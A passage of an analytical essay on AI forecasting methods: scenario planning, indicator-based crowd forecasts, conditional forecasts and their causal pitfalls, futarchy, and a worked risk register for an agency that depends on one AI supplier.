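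Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, 2001) reports two studies of British firms and describes them as exploratory. Even a clear link between planning and performance would be weak evidence that planning helps, since successful companies have more money to spend on planners. The best-known success is Shell, whose planners had described a steep rise in the price of oil before the 1973 crisis. People remember that exercise because it worked, and companies seldom publicise their failures.

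People who run scenario exercises reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Girven says that RAND's goal is preparedness, and the Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are not predictions. This is a fair answer to anyone who complains that a particular story did not come true, since a fire drill is useful even if the building never burns down. But a drill should still make people leave the building faster, and timing them would show whether it does. RAND could run a similar test by randomly choosing half of a group of officials to play Robot Insurgency, giving everyone a different crisis six months later, and comparing how the two halves responded. The experiment would be cheap because the sessions are short and need no preparation. RAND's reports mainly compile what players discussed, which cannot show whether playing improved their decisions.

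### Questions that no exchange lists

Even without that proof, a good exercise can reveal a problem that nobody has thought to trade on. RAND's players discovered within two hours that officials would need different plans for China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and that they might have to choose before they knew which was responsible. A market on whether a major cyberattack will happen this year would give officials a probability, but it would not reveal that problem.

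The software company that depends on one laboratory's model could benefit in the same way. Its risk owner has been watching for a new release that would make the laboratory withdraw the old model. In one ending of Big AI, American companies suspend their services in Europe because of a dispute with regulators. If her company has European customers, she will see that it could lose the model without any new release, and that a second supplier from the same country might become unavailable at the same time. She could not have learned this from a prediction market contract on a launch date.

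The drawback of this breadth is that nobody can score the results. The centre chose not to give probabilities because it wanted readers to take every future seriously. Even so, it lists as a finding that futures without disruption are unlikely, and its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, makes a stronger claim. All five futures are disruptive partly because the team selected them to be thought-provoking, so the lack of a quiet future among them is not evidence against one. The centre's better argument is that existing AI systems could change work and culture even without further progress.

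Some of the stories are already out of date. In Plateau, AI agents lose track during long tasks, and progress is stalling by late 2026. But by METR's measure, the best models could already complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time in February 2026, up from tasks of about 4 minutes a few years earlier. If the centre had given Plateau a 30% chance in 2025, readers could now begin to judge whether that was too high. Diplomacy has matched events better so far, since its safety problems lead to a pause in development during 2026, and Anthropic did delay training its next model that year. But with ten endings, a reader will nearly always find one that resembles the news. The centre has also revised its published scenarios as AI has changed, according to Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, a report to a funder of the project. This keeps them useful to policymakers, but anyone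 who wants to check the original claims has to find an old copy.

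## Putting forecasts into scenarios and risk registers

Planners can make a scenario easier to check by attaching forecasts to it. Philip Tetlock proposed asking clusters of short-term questions that are precise enough to settle and whose answers together make a larger scenario more or less plausible. Since 2020, several groups have tried this with scenarios about AI.

### Breaking a scenario into indicators

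The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested a simple version on its site Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) built three scenarios for 2025 based on whether tension between the United States and China would rise and whether the American AI industry would boom. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", both happen. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms while tension falls, and companies hire remote workers around the world. In "Domestic & Securitized", tension rises, the economy weakens and AI companies depend more on defence money. After consulting experts, the researchers dropped the fourth combination as unlikely.

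Nobody can measure tension directly, so they chose four numbers that tend to change with it. These were the value of trade, visas for highly skilled Chinese workers, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. Foretell's users, mostly graduate students, forecast each number. The researchers then compared the forecast with a projection from past data:

trend departure = (forecast − projection) / size of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

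The users expected $505 billion of trade in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval of $156 billion gives a departure of 0.9 in the direction of more tension. The other three indicators scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average of all four was 0.6.

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely, but not all of their figures support this. Remote software jobs had a departure of 5.2, far larger than any other, and growth in remote work is a sign of Virtually Integrated. Averaging the scores for each scenario, with contrary signs counted as negative, gives about 0.9 for Virtually Integrated, 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and −0.9 for Domestic & Securitized. The researchers sensibly declined to calculate such combined scores because the choice and weighting of indicators would add too much error,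 so their ranking of the scenarios rested on judgement.

Early evidence on accuracy was encouraging. CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* examined 16 settled questions and suggested that crowds might be good at spotting departures from trend. But CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* acknowledged that some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer. The crowd's trade forecast turned out badly. American goods trade with China recovered to about $657 billion in 2021, close to the $647 billion projection the crowd had rejected.

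The method could still serve as a warning system. Officials who disagree about whether the world is heading towards the Domestic & Securitized scenario may agree on what to do if it is. They can then follow the indicators and act when enough of them change. CSET later admitted that crowd forecasting had not become a regular tool for policymakers, partly because the questions they care about are too big to forecast directly.

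### Finding the questions that would change minds

CSET's researchers chose their indicators by judgement, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure which questions are worth asking. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named earlier events that would change that estimate, arranged as a tree in which each event makes the next more or less likely. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions.

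Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. From these answers the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. There are several formulas for this. One simple version is

P(C) × |P(U | C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U | not C) − P(U)|,

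where C is the earlier event, U is the final outcome, and P(U | C) is the probability of U if C happens. Take a forecaster who puts extinction at 2%. An event with a 5% chance would raise her estimate to 12%, and its absence would lower it to about 1.5%. The value of information is 1 percentage point. An event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening is worth 0.1 points, because she will almost certainly learn nothing from it.

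The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would remove, on average, about 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. Another question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would take away people's basic rights or access to services, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Its answer would remove about 3.6%. The best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting platforms would remove 0.28%. Among questions settling by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

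The comparison favours the interviews because the researchers asked for questions that would change people's minds about extinction, whereas platform users choose questions for many other reasons. The sample was also tiny, and forecasters made some of their estimates in under a minute. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and the researchers can't check whether they do until the questions resolve.

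Even good indicators may leave most of a disagreement unresolved. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptics and worried experts debated for weeks. The typical pair's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the outcome of one of the best indicators by 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points. A government whose advisers disagree this much will have to choose a policy without waiting for them to agree.

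Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the institute's questions to the public. Some are paired, so that forecasters estimate the chance of extinction both if an indicator happens and if it does not. The series runs until July 2100, so few of its forecasters will be alive when their forecasts are scored.

### The 2023 workshop on AI policy

An official also wants to know what would happen if she adopted a particular policy. She cannot tell from a 20% forecast whether anything she does would change the probability, and Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason policymakers neglect forecasts. They recommend more conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens.

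*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute produced a set of these in the spring of 2023. The institute had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people worked for two days in teams of AI researchers, policy specialists and at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters.

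The organisers had written four scenarios for 2030, based on how quickly AI would improve and how far companies and countries would cooperate.

- In "The Pause Perdures", societies limit AI to roughly the level that people in 2023 expected of GPT-5.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international organisation controls one system far more capable than all others.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies bring prosperity until about 2028, after which the human population starts to fall and few people understand why.
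- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The experts listed and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the twenty or so most important developments, the teams identified relevant policies and wrote forecasting questions. Five or six people answered each question. The table gives their median forecasts for three of the conditional questions.

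| Outcome | Condition | If the condition holds | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US limits the computing power used to train AI, by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve their own software | The US restricts models' ability to call on themselves through other programs | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve their own software | The US adds a ban on publishing powerful models openly | 60% | 90% |

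Participants gave the restriction in the second row only a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027. Aldred reasoned that anyone worried about self-improving agents could do a lot of good by raising that chance.

He also warned that the forecasts came from very few people and that new information could easily change them. Some of the wording makes the forecasts sound more dramatic than they are. Participants gave a "moderate" AI catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030, but any disaster counted if it led one senior minister from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. They put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 2%.

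The Pause Perdures is already out of date because OpenAI has released models well beyond GPT-5. Conditional forecasts can become outdated in the same way, so officials who want to use them would need forecasters to update them regularly.

### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of a policy

Aldred's advice assumes that restricting models' access to themselves would cause the fall from 90% to 67%. The workshop's own numbers suggest a much smaller effect. Participants gave that restriction a 7% chance and gave both policies together a 5% chance. So in five out of seven futures with the restriction, the ban on open publication is also in force, and the forecast in those futures was 60%. For the average to be 67%, the forecast with the restriction alone must be

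(0.07 × 0.67 − 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.02 ≈ 0.85.

An official who secured only the restriction should therefore expect a fall of about 5 points instead of 23. The 85% figure is rough because it combines medians from a handful of people.

A cause that nobody has listed can mislead her in the same way. Imagine a country that is considering a rule on testing AI models before release, and assume that the rule would have no effect at all. There is an even chance that the country's AI companies are careful. Careful companies don't resist the rule, so it passes 80% of the time, and they have a 5% chance of a serious accident. Careless companies lobby against it, so it passes 20% of the time, and their chance of an accident is 25%. The probability of an accident is then

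- 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9% if the rule passes;
- 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21% if it fails.

In a conditional market, traders bet on whether an accident will happen if a rule passes, and the exchange refunds every bet if the rule fails. A second market covers accidents if the rule fails. If accidents are less than half as likely where the rule passes, but the rule prevents none of them, well-informed traders would set prices of, say, 9 cents in the first market and 21 cents in the second. Both prices would be accurate, but a minister would be wrong to treat the gap between them as the benefit of the rule.

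Accidents can also lead to rules, which makes the rules look dangerous. The workshop's participants thought a catastrophe would raise the chance of limits on computing power from 10% to 30%. If a catastrophe and a quiet period were equally likely, 75% of the futures with limits would include a catastrophe, against 44% of those without. Forecasters can avoid this problem by counting only accidents that happen after the decision on the rule. But Dynomight (2022) points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that a hidden cause could still lead to both the rule and the later accidents.

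Conditional prices are hard to interpret because they don't show why two events are linked. In the first year of the war in Ukraine, prices on Manifold implied an 18% chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone anywhere in Ukraine, and about 5% if it did not. A no-fly zone could have raised the risk by leading to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. Or the declaration could have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would soon take other dangerous steps. Dynomight thought the first explanation was probably right, but traders who believed either one would have set the same price.

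### When the price makes the decision

Governments might also promise to adopt whichever policy the market favours, an idea Robin Hanson calls futarchy. This creates another problem. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Manifold user Bolton Bailey demonstrated it in 2025 with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser reveals which kind B is a day before trading ends. He then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 a share for heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

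Anyone choosing a coin at the start should pick A, but traders pushed B to about 90 cents. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip A, and B's buyers would get their money back, so they would lose only if the price failed to collapse. Similarly, a risky policy could look excellent in a market if everyone expected to learn whether it would work before the government decided.

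In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that such prices are badly misleading, but argued that the problem arises only when new information arrives between the pricing and the decision. Officials can avoid it by announcing the time of the decision in advance and acting on the price at that moment. He also wants people who know what the officials know to trade. On AI policy, this would conflict with the exchanges' recent efforts to keep insiders out.

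Making some decisions at random can fix both problems. Dynomight suggests that a government roll a 20-sided die. On 19 of the numbers it refunds the bets and decides however it likes, and on the last it decides by coin toss and lets the bets stand. Since neither a careful industry nor an earlier accident can influence a coin toss, the two prices differ only by the effect that traders expect the policy to have. Similarly, *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) reports that, in theory, a rule that always picks the highest-priced option does not always reward honest forecasts, but a partly random rule can. In *Decision Selection Bias* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes the less disruptive method of randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a government would otherwise adopt.

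If a die roll cancelled a safety rule and an accident followed that the rule might have prevented, few ministers could defend the decision. Traders would also have less reason to study a question if they expected a refund 95% of the time. It might be more acceptable to choose by lottery which companies must comply with a new rule first. The regulator could then compare their accident rates with those of companies not yet covered.

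The difficulty mostly disappears when an organisation only has to prepare for an event it cannot influence. A small agency's decision to hire a second AI supplier does not change the chance that its main supplier will withdraw a model, so the agency needs only the probability of a withdrawal.

### A worked risk register

In this invented example, a European pensions agency uses one American company's AI model to read claims and draft letters. Its managers fear that the company will withdraw the model for several weeks during 2027. Without preparation, a withdrawal would cost the agency €2 million in overtime, temporary staff and compensation for late payments. A standby contract with another supplier costs €150,000 for the year and would avoid €1.6 million of that loss.

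The contract pays for itself on average if p × €1,600,000 is greater than €150,000, where p is the probability of a withdrawal. The break-even probability is therefore

150,000 / 1,600,000 ≈ 9.4%.

A withdrawal in 2026 shows that the risk is credible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a 12 June order to block all foreign nationals from two new models. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the order followed a report that some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards could be bypassed, and the model returned on 1 July. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* reports that customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft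 had to wait longer.

The agency would have had no time to find another supplier that evening. But Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer with an older version ready could have switched to it. By contrast, when Anthropic delayed training its next model that November, its released models remained available.

One suspension is little evidence of how often they happen. If it was the only one among four leading suppliers in 2026, the rate is 25% per supplier per year. If it was the only one in the four years from 2023, the rate is about 6%. The break-even point is between these estimates, so a better estimate would be useful to the agency.

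Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if the company withdraws the model from all customers for at least 14 consecutive days during 2027. As with contracts on AGI, traders who can earn 5% elsewhere won't correct small errors, so a price of c on this one-year contract is consistent with any probability between 1.05c − 0.05 and 1.05c.

| Price | Probabilities consistent with it | Should the agency buy the standby contract? |
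|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 0% to 3% | No |
| 12 cents | 8% to 13% | The price does not settle it |
| 30 cents | 27% to 32% | Yes |

Any price between about 9 and 14 cents leaves the choice open. This range would be wider in a thinly traded market or one with a large gap between buying and selling prices.

A mistake inside this range costs little. If the true probability is 8%, buying the contract wastes about €22,000 on average, and if it is 13%, going without costs the agency about €58,000. A €100,000 study to refine the estimate would cost more than either mistake. The managers should instead consider how much harm a €2 million loss would do, and buy the contract if the loss would force them to delay pensions.

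A contract on a different event is much harder to use. Suppose traders put the chance of the company pausing training at 40%, and there is no market on withdrawals. If the managers think a withdrawal has a 10% chance after a pause and a 5% chance otherwise, the overall chance is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%, which is too low to justify the standby contract. If they think it has a 20% chance after a pause, the total is 11% and they should buy. The decision then depends on their own estimate of how likely a withdrawal is after a pause, which no trader has priced.

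The estimate of the loss matters as much as the probability. If the second supplier is also American, one government order might remove both models. If the chance of that is one in four, the standby contract would avoid only €1.2 million in losses on average, and the break-even probability would rise to 12.5%. A European supplier, or a model that the agency runs on its own computers, would be worth a higher fee.

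The agency also has an issue to manage, because the company has announced that it will retire the current version of the model on 30 June 2027. The managers don't need a forecast for this, but they need somebody to test the replacement before then. The finished register might look like this.

| | Risk | Issue |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The supplier withdraws the model for several weeks in 2027 | The supplier retires the current version on 30 June 2027 |
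| Likelihood | 8% to 13%, from a market price of 12 cents | Certain |
| Impact | €2 million, or €400,000 with a standby supplier | Claims processing stops on 1 July unless staff have switched |
| Owner | Head of claims | Head of IT |
| Response | Buy the standby contract and test it on 500 old claims | Test the new version in April and switch by 31 May |
| Trigger | Switch suppliers if the model is unavailable for 24 hours | Ask the supplier for an extension if tests are not complete by 15 May |

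The market supplies one cell of this table. The two entries also affect each other, which managers could miss if they looked only at prices. If the company withdraws a newer version, the agency's natural fallback is the old one, which will be unavailable after 30 June. The head of IT will already be testing a replacement in April, so she could test the standby supplier on the same claims at little extra cost.

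If the managers decide to wait, they need a trigger for buying the standby as well as one for switching to it. They might authorise the head of claims to sign the standby contract if the market price stays above 14 cents for two weeks. She should also be able to sign if the American government announces a review of the supplier's models, because a thin market may be slow to react. If setting up the standby takes six weeks, either trigger could still come too late. The June 2026 order came three days after the models launched and took effect within hours.

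After switching suppliers during a withdrawal, the head of claims has to decide when to switch back. When Fable 5 returned, it came with a new filter that diverted some requests to an older model, so she should rerun the 500 test claims before relying on the restored service.
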